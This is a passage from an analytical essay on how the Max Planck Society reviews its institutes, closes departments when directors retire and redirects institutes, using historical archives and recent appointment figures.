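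Rapporteurs add another kind of independence. Institutes can suggest names, but the rapporteurs have no recent history with the boards. They are well placed to notice when a board is too friendly to an institute, but less likely to notice when a field has gone stale, since the Society picks them for their ability to assess that field. The preference for people who have not done the job before keeps rapporteurs from becoming insiders, but it also means that none of them remembers what the previous rapporteurs recommended six years earlier. They have to get that information from the Vice President's office and the written reports.

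Finally, the Vice President presents the results of each Research Field Commission to the Senate, whose outside members have no stake in any department. Hans Zacher, a former President, argued in 1994 that these members gave the Society legitimacy and helped it carry through closures. Balcar and Renn, who report his remark, also write that the Senate came to depend on the Executive Committee as the Society grew. The committee had more detailed information and drafted the Senate's decisions, and the Senate usually followed its drafts.

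For reviews, the Senate probably works best as a last check. Its outside members can ask why the Society has not acted on a bad result, but only if the result is still recognisable when it reaches them. By then it has passed from the board to the commission and then to the Vice President, who helped choose the reviewers, attended the visits and chaired the commission. A deputy must be involved if the Vice President's own institute is under review, but there is no similar arrangement for ordinary reviews, in which the Vice President takes part in almost every step.

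### The confidentiality of the reports

Board members and rapporteurs must keep the status reports, assessments and recommendations confidential indefinitely, even after they leave. Junior group leaders have a right to see at least the part that concerns them, while the managing director informs the rest of the staff only in general terms. Outsiders can often find out who sat on a board and when it met, but not what it recommended or whether the institute complied.

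There are decent reasons for keeping these reports private. Status reports can contain unpublished results, and reviewers in a small field would write more cautiously about a powerful colleague if everyone could read their comments. A public verdict could also harm doctoral students who had no say in the topic. Frank private reports are probably better at changing minds than polite public ones.

The Society's claims for its reviews are very hard to check. In its 2019 brochure, it cites its 18 Nobel laureates and its many papers in leading journals as proof that the evaluation system works, but an organisation that hires outstanding scientists and funds them generously would win prizes with or without advisory boards. Testing the boards' effect would require knowing how often they advised a department to change direction, how often the department did so, and whether it would have changed anyway.

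The Society could publish some of this without exposing anyone. For each six-year cycle, it could report how many departments across all the institutes received a clearly negative judgement and how many lost money as a result. Readers would need to interpret the figures carefully, because a cycle with no budget cuts could mean that the boards were too lenient, that the departments were good, or that directors had dropped their weakest projects before the reviewers arrived.

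## What the archives show about closures from 1949 to 2005

Historians have reconstructed the Society's past closures mainly from its own files, in a research programme that the Society itself funded from 2014 to 2022. Kocka, Reinhardt and colleagues write in *Einleitung* (2024), the introduction to the resulting book, that involving outside historians secured the programme's independence. Two of the programme's three leaders worked outside the Society. The third, Jürgen Renn, ran one of the Society's departments in Berlin for most of that time.

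The Society gave the historians access to unpublished files up to 2002, and up to 2005 for those on its expansion into eastern Germany, and they also held about 100 interviews. The institute for coal research kept its archive closed to them, and a legal historian from another Max Planck institute checked their texts before publication for breaches of privacy and other rights. The book is often blunt about the Society's leaders, though these arrangements could have softened some of its judgements.

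The choice of sources may matter more. Balcar (2024), in *Die MPG in ihrer Zeit*, relied mainly on the minutes of the Senate, the Executive Committee and their advisory bodies. Minutes are good evidence of what presidents and administrators wanted but much weaker evidence of whether informed outsiders would have closed the same departments.

### Retirement at 68

Until 1949, directors held office for life. From that year, they normally left office automatically at 68. Each retirement forced the Society to decide whether to continue the department or institute, redirect it to another branch of research, or close it. Balcar considers these retirements special opportunities to change direction, especially when many directors retired close together, as in the 1960s and 1990s.

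In the early years, a single retirement could put a whole institute's future in doubt, because most institutes had one director who decided everything. From 1964 the Society formally allowed several directors to lead an institute together, and within a few years this was common. A retirement then usually left only one department without a director.

### Growth until 1972

For most of the 1950s and 1960s the Society did not have to give up old fields to enter new ones. It employed 418 scientists in 1950 and 1,431 in 1970. Between 1960 and 1972 the number of permanent posts in its budget grew by 175%, and the number of directors and other Scientific Members by 63%. Friedrich Schneider, the Society's chief administrator, told a planning meeting in 1973 that the Society's range of fields in those years had historical causes, some going back to the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, and had not resulted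 from planning.

The Society still closed or gave up some institutes while it was growing. Around 1970 it handed its institute for silicate research to the Fraunhofer Society, which does applied research, and by the early 1970s it had begun to close its agricultural institutes. But these look like exceptions. Kocka and colleagues report that more than 100 institutes did research for the Society at some time between 1948 and 2002, and that 80 existed at the end, so at least twenty or so must have closed, merged or left. This rough minimum does not count closed departments in institutes that survived, and it cannot be divided neatly into periods.

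### Closing departments to pay for new ones

The growth ended in the early 1970s. The Society's budget rose by an average of 9.2% a year between 1968 and 1978, but only by 1.6% after adjusting for wage and price increases, and from 1974 its real spending stayed below its 1973 level. During the growth years it had also promised to build several very expensive institutes, including those for solid-state research and astronomy. Early in 1973 its finance department estimated that barely 1% of the expected budget increases would be free for new projects until 1977.

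Reimar Lüst, an astrophysicist who became president in 1972, responded with a policy he called flexibility. The Society would stop existing research to start new research with the same money and posts. He ran the policy through a planning committee of the Senate, which included directors, industrialists, science officials and the heads of the French and British research councils. Formally, the committee could only advise, but the deciding bodies usually adopted its recommendations unchanged.

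Government officials on the committee favoured cutting posts everywhere by the same proportion, so that each institute would have to prove what it needed. The scientists unanimously rejected this. Lüst said such cuts were easy to carry out but ignored the institutes' particular needs. A shortage of money forced the Society to cut, but scientists kept control over where the cuts fell.

The committee first hoped to use a new limit on directors' terms as a tool of research planning. The Society's 1972 reform had introduced fixed periods of leadership, which led to the seven-year terms in the 1974 rules. But a majority of the commission that worked out the procedure refused to use the limit this way and insisted on continuity. Balcar blames directors who defended their privileges, and thinks the Society missed a unique opportunity. The majority's insistence on continuity helps to explain why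 renewal is the default in the rules.

The remaining option was retirement. In spring 1975 more than 50 Scientific Members were between 60 and 68. The administration expected at least half of them to retire within five years and another 20 to 25 by 1983, which would let the Society reconsider how to use about a third of its research capacity. It called this perhaps the only chance to keep some flexibility while the number of posts was not growing.

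When Lüst left office in 1984, he reported that in twelve years the Society had closed twenty institutes, departments and research facilities, moved more than 600 posts, founded ten institutes and started seven temporary project groups. The forecasts of 1975 imply about six retirements a year, or roughly 70 over his presidency. If each closure had followed one retirement, between a quarter and a third of retirements would have ended in closure. The true share is uncertain because Lüst was describing his own record, some closures covered whole institutes, and others may not have followed a retirement.

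Some closures followed retirements. The Society closed Jürgen Aschoff's department at the institute for behavioural physiology when he retired, although he had been one of its most influential figures. In 1978 the Fritz Haber Institute in Berlin ended its polymer research after Rolf Hosemann and Kurt Ueberreiter retired. A commission of the responsible Section had recommended ending this research as part of a new direction for the institute.

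Scientists and companies in Germany and abroad protested against the decision to end polymer research in Berlin, and the chemical industry's association and two learned societies lobbied for a new institute. Germany's main science advisory council recommended one in 1980. In 1982, four years after the Society dropped the field in Berlin, its Senate founded the Max Planck Institute for Polymer Research in Mainz. A chemical industry fund paid for half of the new institute's initial equipment. The Berlin work may still have been the wrong work to continue, and closing it did free the Berlin institute to change, but the Society did not give up polymer research.

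### Which institutes came under scrutiny

In 1975 the administration sorted the Society's institutes into those that needed no action, those with open questions about their direction, size or structure, and those that needed a decision. A count of the entries by Section shows that some Sections received more scrutiny than others. One physics institute appears twice because its parts fell into different groups.

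| Section | No action needed | Open questions | Decision needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Chemistry, physics and technology | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| Humanities and social sciences | 7 | 0 | 2 |

Alfred Gierer, a director at the institute for virus research, complained in 1973 that only the biological and medical Section was seriously questioning its institutes. The list partly supports his complaint. Two-thirds of that Section's entries raised questions or needed a decision, compared with fewer than a third in the other two Sections. The biological and medical Section's share of the Society's employees fell from 49% in 1973 to 37% in 1985, while the share of the chemistry, physics and technology Section rose from 43% to 56%.

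This is good evidence that the Society as a whole could change its mix of fields, but weaker evidence that closures caused the change, because several of the large institutes promised in the 1960s belonged to the Section that grew. The Section in biology and medicine may also have had more institutes with real problems, or more directors near retirement.

Some institutes on the list stayed open. The institutes for nuclear physics, chemistry and plant breeding research all needed a decision in 1975, and all three still exist. So does the education research institute in Berlin, now the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In some of these cases, the scrutiny may have led to new appointments that kept the institute worth having, which a count of closures would not show.

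### Resistance from directors and a change of president

According to Balcar, many directors regarded the closure of their department as contempt for their life's work and used every means they had to keep the department going. Some gave staff permanent contracts shortly before retiring. Lüst's successor, the chemist Heinz Staab, described an institute that had hired a 29-year-old scientist without a doctorate on a permanent contract four years before the director retired. The next director, or the Society, would then have had to pay that salary for more than three decades.

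Departments could also protect themselves through favourable reports. The bodies that examined institutes in the early 1970s consisted largely of the Society's own members and often judged the institutes too favourably. The planning committee therefore made more use of visiting committees of outside scientists, around the time the Society was introducing its scientific advisory boards.

Staab became president in 1984 and at first continued Lüst's policy, though half-heartedly. He appealed to directors to leave their departments "swept clean" when they retired, with no permanent staff blocking the posts. In January 1986 he complained to the assembled directors about their lack of loyalty to the Society. That November the Executive Committee decided that institutes needed all the posts and money freed by retirements to appoint successors. By 1987 the Society's stated aim was to secure the status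 quo, and it would concentrate on filling vacancies at existing institutes. Staab argued that new appointments, too, bring scientific renewal.

That is true of some appointments, but the policy gave up the chance to move a post from one institute to another.

The reversal also suggests that a shortage of money alone does not make an organisation close things. Staab said in 1986 that the budget was 2% below its 1972 level in real terms. The pressure was easing by then, as inflation fell and modest real growth returned, and this probably made the change easier. Still, the retirement rule was the same under both presidents, and Lüst had pushed closures through against opposition, which Staab was tired of doing.

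Something similar happened to the temporary project groups. The planning committee saw the usual institute life of 20 to 25 years as a problem and wanted groups that would end after about five. The first three, on lasers, social law and the psychology of language, did well, and the Society turned all of them into institutes. Their success made them hard to close, and Lüst warned that refusing the language group its preferred site in the Netherlands would end its work.

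### The Starnberg institute

The best-known closure of these years was that of an institute in Starnberg, near Munich, and it began with a director's retirement. The Society had opened the institute in 1970 for the physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. It was named for its task, research on the living conditions of the scientific-technical world, and one of its concerns was how to prevent nuclear war. The philosopher and sociologist Jürgen Habermas joined as second director in 1971 and worked on a theory of modern society.

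Weizsäcker retired in 1980 at 68, and the Society did not continue his department. It intended to keep an institute for the social sciences with Habermas, who was then 51, but he resigned in 1981 and the Society ended the social science programme as well. A Max Planck Institute for Psychological Research in Munich followed. Only the end of Weizsäcker's department depended on the retirement rule. Without Habermas's resignation, a good part of the institute would probably have survived for years.

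Scientific doubts may have been part of the reason. In 1975, five years before Weizsäcker's retirement, the administration listed Starnberg among the institutes that needed a decision. That category covered research direction, size and structure together, so the list does not show which of these worried the leadership.

There are also signs that politics played a part. Starnberg and the education research institute in Berlin had both experimented for some years with giving staff a say in running the institute, which caused considerable conflict. They were also the only two humanities and social science institutes on the list of those needing a decision. The conflicts probably affected how the leadership saw them, though the overlap may be a coincidence, since both institutes did unusual work on contested public questions. The Max Planck Society's *Dr Ariane Leendertz* page lists a study by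 the historian that treats Starnberg as a case in the Society's dealings with the public and the media from 1969 to 1981.

The Berlin institute survived, however, so experiments with staff participation were not enough to close an institute. At Starnberg, both directors also left within about a year.

Saving money is the weakest explanation for the Starnberg closure. Posts were scarce, and closing an institute freed some for use elsewhere. But the Society expected to pay about DM 1 million in compensation to some 16 Starnberg employees, or more than DM 60,000 each. For 42 employees of its institute for agricultural labour and engineering, it needed DM 464,000, or about DM 11,000 each. If the leadership had only wanted to save money cheaply, it could have done so elsewhere. Most plausibly, doubts about the programme and irritation with the institute together led to the closure, and retirement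 gave the Society an occasion to act on both.

### New institutes in the east and cuts in the west

The Society quickly began to grow again after reunification. Federal and state politicians wanted it to quickly become as well represented in eastern Germany as in the west, and it founded 18 institutes there. At the same time, it had to make further cuts in the west, including closing whole institutes.

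*Wissenschaftler auf Zeit* (Leendertz 2020), a study of the Society's employment policy, puts the number of institutes in 1986 at 63. Adding the 18 eastern institutes and two new western ones, for computer science in Saarbrücken and marine microbiology in Bremen, makes 83. In 2002 there were 80, so at least three older institutes must have closed or merged. The real number was probably higher, because the Society founded other western institutes in these years and small research units may have been counted differently in the two totals. The calculation also leaves out departments that closed inside surviving institutes.

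The cuts of the 1990s had a different cause from those of the 1970s. Lüst's committee had closed departments to pay for fields that scientists had chosen. In the 1990s the first decision was where to put new sites, and scientists then had to find good subjects and directors for them. The western cuts may still have fallen on the weakest work, but an excellent western department could now be closed because of a national commitment unrelated to its field.

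### The protests of 1996

In 1996 staff at two western institutes protested against closure proposals. The two were the institute for aeronomy in Lindau, which studied the upper atmosphere and space near the Earth, and the institute for history in nearby Göttingen. Both had been in the group that needed no action in 1975.

The aeronomy institute in Lindau had already been through a crisis more than twenty years before the protests. In 1973 both of its directors were due to retire, and the Society's leaders saw an offer to take over a meteorological institute in Hamburg as a way to set the aeronomy institute back on course. A commission of experts discussed the aeronomy institute's future. The retirements and the outside interest in a related field gave the Society an ideal opportunity to close it, but the Society kept it open and founded its meteorology institute in Hamburg.

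Neither of the history institute's two directors was close to retirement in 1996. Closing the institute would have taken it away from people who expected to lead it for years, which closure at retirement is supposed to avoid.

Neither institute closed. The aeronomy institute concentrated on the solar system and took the name Max Planck Institute for Solar System Research in 2004. The history institute kept its field at first and changed it after 2005.

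A shortage of money in the west, which had political causes, seems to have started this dispute. Scientific judgement presumably influenced which institutes came up for closure, but it is hard to say how much, because a leadership that has to save money will look for scientific reasons to close institutes. It is also hard to say what saved them. The protests may have worked, as they had for polymer research. The Senate may also have been persuaded that the institutes were better than the proposals implied, or been reluctant to remove sitting directors. In Lindau, at least, the later change of direction gave the Society some of what a closure would have achieved, with less harm to the staff.

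### Fixed-term contracts made closing easier

Closing a department is much simpler if most of its scientists are due to leave anyway, but in the 1970s most had permanent contracts. According to Leendertz, 15.7% of scientists below director level who were paid from core funding had fixed-term contracts in 1976. The share rose to 34.5% in 1996, 57.9% in 2006 and 69.2% in 2016. These figures exclude staff on project grants and almost all doctoral students. The number of permanent scientists fell from 1,555 in 1986 to 1,183 in 2006, while the Society grew.

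Leendertz analysed the records of the Senate, the Executive Committee and the assembly of directors from 1973 to 2002. She found that the push for fixed-term contracts nearly always came from the president and the central administration. In the 1970s and 1980s they worried that an ageing permanent staff would block posts for younger scientists. Around 2000 they believed that the Society needed as much flexibility as possible to compete with leading American and British universities. The Society wanted to close outdated departments and offer new directors as many empty posts as it could. The history programme supported her research, so her study is not fully separate from the Society's own history, though its conclusions are uncomfortable for the Society.

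The rules on contracts tightened in steps. Lüst's 1974 guideline recommended but did not require fixed-term contracts for scientists up to the age of 33. Staab made the guideline binding in 1984, raised the age limit to 35 and allowed a series of contracts lasting up to seven years in total. In the 1990s and 2000s the Society capped the share of permanent contracts at each institute. The works council had wanted to cap fixed-term contracts at 25% instead.

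Lüst's twenty closures took place while the great majority of core-funded scientists had permanent jobs, so the Society did not need a mostly temporary staff to close departments. But it had to find people other work or pay them to leave. Closures and restructuring affected 237 employees between 1978 and 1987, 78 of them scientists. More than half of the 237 resigned with compensation, about 100 moved to other jobs in the Society, and the Society dismissed only seven.

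Fixed-term contracts spared the organisation most of that effort and expense but shifted the burden to individuals. A permanent employee of a closing department could claim another post or money, while a scientist whose contract ran out normally could claim neither. Juliane Scholz, who wrote the part of Balcar's chapter on employment, concludes that the Society put most of the burden of flexibility on its scientific staff and left its directors' privileges almost untouched. By her count, which includes guests, fellowship holders and project staff, 73% of scientific personnel were already temporary in 1990.

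Directors chose their department's research programme and had secure positions until 68, while the staff who carried it out had to leave after a few years. Until the director retired, the staff had little reason to challenge the programme, because their next job might depend on the director's reference.

### Continuity and renewal

The historians judge the Society favourably overall. Kocka, Reinhardt and Renn (2024), in *Metamorphosen und Kontinuitäten*, attribute much of its success to its flexibility and variety, and to a balance between persistence and adaptation that often worked. They also record failures and missed opportunities. The Society sometimes backed the wrong field and often adopted subjects that others had started, especially in the United States and at German universities.

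An organisation that seldom invents new fields can still avoid entrenchment by noticing good work elsewhere and making room for it. How the Society made that room matters more than the fact that it followed others. Balcar and Renn find that much of its renewal came from new lines of research that branched off from existing institutes. Even the expansion of the 1990s drew mainly on institutes and groups of fields that the Society already had. This is real renewal, but it favours subjects close to those already present, and an unrelated field has no parent institute to argue for its inclusion.

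They also find that the Society's mix of fields was partly a matter of chance, since it became especially strong in subjects that were in fashion during its two periods of rapid growth, the 1960s and the 1990s. If the Society had regularly closed departments and moved the money to where it was most useful, the date of a budget increase should have mattered less. In their view, the checks and balances that kept the Society stable could also turn into resistance to innovation. For most of the period, then, new money affected what the Society studied more than closures did. The main exception was the years under Lüst, and it depended on a tight budget, many retirements and a president willing to use them.

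## Institutes that changed direction after 2005

The Society is again going through a wave of retirements like the one Lüst used in the 1970s. Kooperation international, a German information site on research cooperation, relayed a forecast from the magazine *Science* that about 200 of the 300 director posts would fall vacant by 2030. The forecast dates from 2020 at the latest, because Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, covered the accompanying drive to recruit 20 directors when the Society had 18 Nobel laureates, a number it passed in 2020.

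If directors served 22 years each and retired at an even rate, about 150 posts would come free in eleven years. The forecast of 200 vacancies therefore implies an unusually good opportunity to change fields. If closing departments when their directors retire works against entrenched agendas, the effect should be easiest to see in these years.

### Appointments since 2019

The Max Planck Society appointed 11 directors in 2019 and 38 from 2021 to 2023. For 2024 and 2025, its announcements give only the number of women appointed. *More women directors than ever before* (2025) reports 12 in 2024, and *Four women join Max Planck science leadership* reports four in 2025. Two men who started in October 2025 and spring 2026 bring the total to at least 67.

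This minimum leaves out everyone appointed in 2020 and all the men appointed in 2024. In 2023, nine of the 14 new directors were women. If women made up the same share in 2024, the Society appointed about 19 directors that year. Allowing for the other gaps, the true total since 2019 is probably around 90. Some of these directors took up new posts, so the number of vacancies filled must be lower.

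That is slow compared with the forecast. The Society appointed just under 13 directors a year from 2021 to 2023, and twelve years at that pace would produce about 150 by the end of 2030. Unless the pace rises, as it may have done in 2024, several dozen posts will stand empty, disappear or become something other than directorships. The Society may be keeping some posts empty until a colleague retires, but they produce no research in the meantime.

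To widen the choice of candidates, the Society hired three scouting officers in 2019, one for each Section, and made their jobs permanent in 2021. They search worldwide for possible directors and suggest them to the institutes and committees. This could reduce entrenchment, because when an institute proposes a familiar candidate, its Section now has others to consider. However, a longer list does not help much if everyone on it works in the institute's old field.

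### What the Society counts as a change

The Max Planck Society has published two counts of how many appointments changed something. The later count is in its *Pakt für Forschung und Innovation* (2024), a report to the federal and state governments on the agreement that secures its budget until 2030.

| Period | Directors appointed | Counted as a change | What the Society counted |
|---|---|---|---|
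| 2019 | 11 | 6 (55%) | Appointments that help to realign an institute |
| 2021–2023 | 38 | 20 (53%) | Appointments that changed the Society's research profile |
| 2024 | at least 12 | no figure | |
| 2025 | at least 5 | no figure | |

The two percentages are close, but they measure different things. An institute can change direction by taking up a subject that the Society already covers elsewhere, which leaves the Society's overall profile much the same. Jean-Louis van Gelder, one of the directors appointed in 2019, is a lawyer and psychologist who uses virtual reality to study why people decide to commit burglary. He joined the institute in Freiburg that had previously specialised in foreign and international criminal law. His appointment was plainly a new direction for the institute, but less of one for the Society, which already employed many psychologists.

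"Realignment" is also the Society's own label, and many appointments could reasonably count as either realignment or continuity. Krishna Gummadi became a director in 2019 at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, where he already worked. His research includes the fairness of automated decisions. An observer could fairly call his appointment either a promotion from within or an opening towards social questions.

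The Society has a reason to count such cases as changes. It agreed with its funders that at least 40% of appointments would change its research profile, and it reports its own results. Sixteen of the 38 appointments would have met that target. There is no sign that the Society has manipulated the figure, but 20 is more likely to be too high than too low.

Even if the count is taken at face value, 18 of the 38 appointments left the research profile unchanged. With the other 20 changing it and directorships lasting 22 years, a post would change field about once every 42 years.

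According to the Max Planck Society, most of the 20 changes gave a department a new profile after its director retired, which is how closure is supposed to work. But neither count shows which research stopped. For example, the pact report's list of new and realigned institutes includes one formed in 2022 by merging the Society's Göttingen institutes for experimental medicine and biophysical chemistry, and a merger need not end any line of research.

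A new institute may not displace anything. In 2019 the Society opened one for cybersecurity and privacy in Bochum with two founding directors. By the time a third arrived in December 2023, the institute had also set up six research groups. The subject and the posts were new, and no director in Bochum had to give up a department for them. Institutes that already had an established field are more useful for seeing what is given up when the field changes.

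### Göttingen: two changes in twenty years

The Max Planck Institute for History in Göttingen had survived the closure proposal of 1996. Its two directors, Otto Gerhard Oexle and Hartmut Lehmann, whose departments covered medieval and modern history, retired in 2004. The Max Planck Society said it could not find scholars of international standing to replace them. In February 2006 the humanities Section began to discuss phasing out both departments. It recommended closure, and the Senate confirmed the recommendation on 24 March.

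The decision took less than two months, after about two years in which the Society had no successors. The Society said that the institute's research had long had an excellent reputation, and that its leadership could find no way to continue the existing work. On this account, the closure rule gave the Society an opportunity to change direction, but it wanted to continue in the same field and changed only because it could not recruit.

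There are reasons to be a little sceptical of this account. The Society also said that its committees had long been discussing questions in the new field, so it had an alternative well before February 2006. Leaders who half want a different subject may give up a search sooner. It was also presumably hard to attract a famous historian to an institute that the Society had considered closing ten years earlier. The failed search could therefore reflect how the Society had treated the institute as easily as it could reflect the field's loss of its best people.

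The Society planned to replace history with research on social integration in culturally mixed societies, combined with the comparative history of religion. Only the latter might have been familiar to a historian from the old institute. The new institute opened in 2007 as the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Religious and Ethnic Diversity. The Society denied that it was turning away from history, and pointed to its institutes for art history in Italy, for the history of science in Berlin and for European legal history in Frankfurt. But these are specialised, and none was an obvious place to study medieval society in general.

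The second change began when three director posts at the new institute were vacant. The Max Planck Society's *Expanding research on inequality and conflict* describes how the Society used these vacancies to turn the institute towards social inequality, conflict and changes in democracy. The sociologist Steffen Mau started in October 2025. The political scientist Ursula Daxecker followed in January 2026 and will study how political institutions affect whether conflicts turn violent. By March 2026 the Senate had renamed the institute the Max Planck Institute for Political and Social Sciences, and the President was still negotiating with other candidates.

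Both new directors began part-time, Mau for six months and Daxecker for eight. An institute in this position formally exists for some time before it has working departments, and a new director then has to hire a group and set up the research. The new programme will probably not produce much before 2028.

This change was smaller than the one in 2006. Mau has worked on borders and mobility, and Daxecker on political violence, so a researcher who studied migration or ethnic conflict at the old institute could probably find related work at the new one, while a medievalist in 2007 had much less chance of doing so.

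The Göttingen site is good evidence that the Society can change an institute's subject completely, and do it again after 18 years. It made both changes, in 2006 and 2025, when several posts were vacant at once. The diversity programme lasted about as long as one generation of directors, as one would expect from the Harnack principle.

These two cases are weaker evidence that the Society corrects entrenched agendas. It did not say in either case that the old research had little left to contribute. Ayelet Shachar, one of the diversity institute's directors, had won the Leibniz Prize, Germany's highest research award, in 2019. The Society's announcements of such changes rarely criticize past work, so it may have had unstated doubts. But in 2006 many historians would surely have left the money where it was.

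The Society did not announce how many staff either change affected. Most of them probably left when their contracts ended, which does not count as a dismissal. The Max Planck Society has a higher share of fixed-term staff than comparable German research organisations, and it says one reason is that its institutes change research topics more often.

### Stuttgart: new departments beside old ones

The Max Planck Institute for Metals Research in Stuttgart became the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in 2011 and gained a second site in Tübingen. The move from metals to machine learning was a larger change of subject than either of the changes in Göttingen.

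But the change was also gentler, because the Society added new departments beside the old ones, which could continue until their directors retired. Some directors from the metals institute stayed on under the new name, among them Gisela Schütz, a physicist who works on magnetism. Bernhard Schölkopf, who led the work on machine learning, had already been a director at the Society's institute for biological cybernetics in Tübingen.

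This approach lets the Society start work in a new field as soon as it finds the right people, without taking a department away from anyone. The main disadvantage is that the Society has to pay for both the old field and the new one for some years. A growing budget can cover this, but it would have been very difficult under Lüst, when almost no money was free for new projects.

The move also fits Balcar and Renn's finding that, in earlier decades, much of the Society's renewal branched off from its existing institutes. Machine learning was new to the Stuttgart institute, but the Society had been funding it for years at another institute in Tübingen, about 30 kilometres away. Someone there could already argue for the field and show good results.

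The timing was fortunate, because deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had its breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, a year after the institute changed its name. Schölkopf was best known for kernel methods, a different approach that neural networks soon overtook in many applications. The institute prospered anyway, partly because the Society had chosen a broad field and a person who could change topics within it. Much of Schölkopf's later work was on how machines can learn about cause and effect, and in 2019 he won the Körber Prize, a major European science award.

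A director can change an institute's direction without a new appointment. Pesquisa FAPESP quotes the biologist Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard, a Nobel laureate and former director, as saying that directors can even change their field if they like. In a subject that moves as fast as machine learning, a director who changes topic three times in 20 years may do more against entrenchment than any successor could. The Society's counts of realignment cover only new appointments, so they would not include such changes.

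Since 2016 the institute has been part of Cyber Valley, a research cluster for artificial intelligence and robotics in Stuttgart and Tübingen. The Max Planck Society calls the cluster the largest centre of its kind in Europe and reports that nearly 50 young companies belong to its start-up network. This is a good outcome by most standards, but it does not prove that the Society was right to give up metals research in Stuttgart, which could also have produced useful results and companies.

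Part of the older expertise has a new use in bionic systems, which combine technology with living bodies. In May 2023 about 50 researchers from the two universities and two Max Planck institutes in the area began working on these systems together. Their fields include materials science as well as robotics and neuroscience, because soft robots and implants need suitable materials. This work is very different from that of a metals department, but a materials scientist in Stuttgart could have applied some existing knowledge to it.

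### Jena: three subjects in thirty years

The institute in Jena has changed subject faster than either of the others. The Society founded it in 1993, during the expansion into eastern Germany, to study economic systems. In 2014 it became an institute for the science of human history, where geneticists, linguists and archaeologists studied the human past together. In June 2022 it became the Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology.

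Economics lasted 21 years in Jena, about the length of one directorship, which fits a change of field at retirement. The Society still has economists at its institute in Bonn for research on collective goods, but it no longer had an institute in the east devoted to economics.

The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History in Jena kept that subject for only eight years. Its founding directors, the geneticist Johannes Krause and the psychologist Russell Gray, were far from retirement when they moved to the Society's institute for evolutionary anthropology in Leipzig around 2020. They took their research on ancient DNA and on the evolution of languages and cultures with them. The Society had moved this field about 70 kilometres, but anyone who counted institutes would wrongly conclude that it had dropped the field.

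Their departure left an institute with buildings, staff and a budget but without much of its original programme. The Max Planck Society describes the geoanthropology institute as a realignment of the human history institute. The new institute studies climate change, species loss, the overuse of natural resources and how human communities can last. Its founding director, Jürgen Renn, came from the history of science institute in Berlin, so both the idea and the director came from inside the Society.

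The Society made the first two appointments through different Sections, one in the humanities and one in the physical sciences, and planned a third through a Section in biology. This seems a sensible precaution for an institute meant to cross disciplines. If a single Section recommended all the directors, the institute could easily drift back towards that Section's own fields. Involving three Sections may also make later changes harder, because three groups of scientists would have an interest in keeping their part of the institute.

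Even so, the institute has grown slowly. The second department, for Earth system science, started only in 2024, two years after the institute was founded. If finding a director took two years for each of the three departments, and assembling a full group took another two, the institute would reach its intended size in about 2028, 14 years after the economics programme ended.

Jena shows that a Max Planck institute can change subject in much less time than a director's career lasts. But the second change happened because two leading scientists moved to another institute, and as far as outsiders can tell, retirement and review had little to do with it. The Society can encourage such moves by offering good conditions elsewhere, but it cannot schedule them, and the directors with the most entrenched agendas are probably the least likely to want to leave.

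### Bremen: a broader version of the same field

The Max Planck Institute for Marine Microbiology in Bremen is changing in a more ordinary way, through the appointment of new directors. The climate scientist Tatiana Ilyina and the ecologist Jean-Baptiste Raina joined as directors in spring 2026, while three others, Rudolf Amann, Nicole Dubilier and Marcel Kuypers, were still in office. The institute's *Double expertise* (2026) presents the two appointments as the start of a generational change that will broaden its research.

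Both newcomers fit in well with the institute's existing work, and a microbiologist there could work with either of them without changing subject. Ilyina builds computer models of the Earth system and will add recent findings from microbiology to them, which should improve estimates of how much carbon the ocean takes up. Raina studies how microbes interact with each other and with larger sea creatures over distances of thousandths of a millimetre.

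One would expect this when three directors stay and help choose the newcomers. The overlap also lets the new directors learn how the institute works from people who have run it for years, and doctoral students do not lose their supervisors all at once.

None of this makes Bremen an entrenched institute. The ocean's role in the climate is an important question, and informed outsiders might well have chosen the same two people. Bringing a climate modeller into a microbiology institute is also a real change that the Society could reasonably count as a realignment. But Bremen did not ask whether the money would be better spent on research into something other than the sea, which would have been a strange question with three directors and their departments in place.

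The same pattern can appear when a post is advertised. In *Director (m/f/d) at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science* (2024), published in April, the Max Planck Society sought someone to lead one of the institute's three departments. The Society asked for a strong record in or near the history of science and for someone who would complement and develop the institute's agenda. This left plenty of room for new ideas within the subject, but the Society had chosen the subject before anyone applied.

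### What a count of every succession would add

These cases suggest that an institute changes subject most completely when most or all of its directors have left. This happened both times in Göttingen, and seems to have largely happened in Jena in 2022. In Stuttgart and Bremen, where directors stayed, the Society added to the existing research.

However, three of the four institutes are included because they changed direction. Just as many institutes might have replaced all their directors and kept their field, but they would go unnoticed because their field and name stayed the same. These cases show that complete changes are possible and roughly how long they take, but not how common they are or whether empty posts cause them.

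A count of every succession could do both. It would cover every post that a director has left since about 2005, including those the Society never refilled, and compare each director's field with the successor's. At about 13 a year, there would be fewer than 300 successions, which a small team could classify by hand from publications. The classifiers should not know which appointments the Society regards as realignments. They would also need several categories, since a successor may come from the same speciality, another part of the same discipline or a different discipline.

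Recording how many directors remained in office at each succession would test the pattern in these cases. Suppose, for illustration, that the discipline changed in 12 of 20 successions at institutes with no director left, but in only 50 of 250 where other directors remained. The rates would be 60% and 20%, and it would make sense for the Society to let retirements at an institute coincide. If both rates were around 25%, having no director left would matter much less than the cases suggest, and another factor, such as the President's wishes or the state of the budget, would have to explain the changes at Göttingen and Jena.

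The count should also include what happened to each institute's old field. If half of the apparent changes were moves between institutes, like the one from Jena to Leipzig, individual institutes would be changing much more than the Society as a whole.

Even a perfect count would measure change and not entrenchment. It would be a warning sign of entrenchment if, when a director retired, the Society appointed another in the same speciality while good universities were cutting posts in it. This would not be proof, since the Society is supposed to support work that others neglect.

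The figure of 53% could also be compared with how often universities change the field of a chair when its holder retires. Their rate should be well below the Society's, because they have a curriculum to cover. If universities also changed the field of about half their chairs at retirement, closing the department would add little to the effect of an ordinary vacancy.

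## Studies of what happens when a leading scientist leaves a field

Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Closing a department when its director retires seems a gentler way to get the same result. The Max Planck Society's record cannot show whether this works, but economists have come closer to an answer by studying leading scientists who died while active, since the timing of their deaths often had little to do with the state of their fields.

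### 452 early deaths

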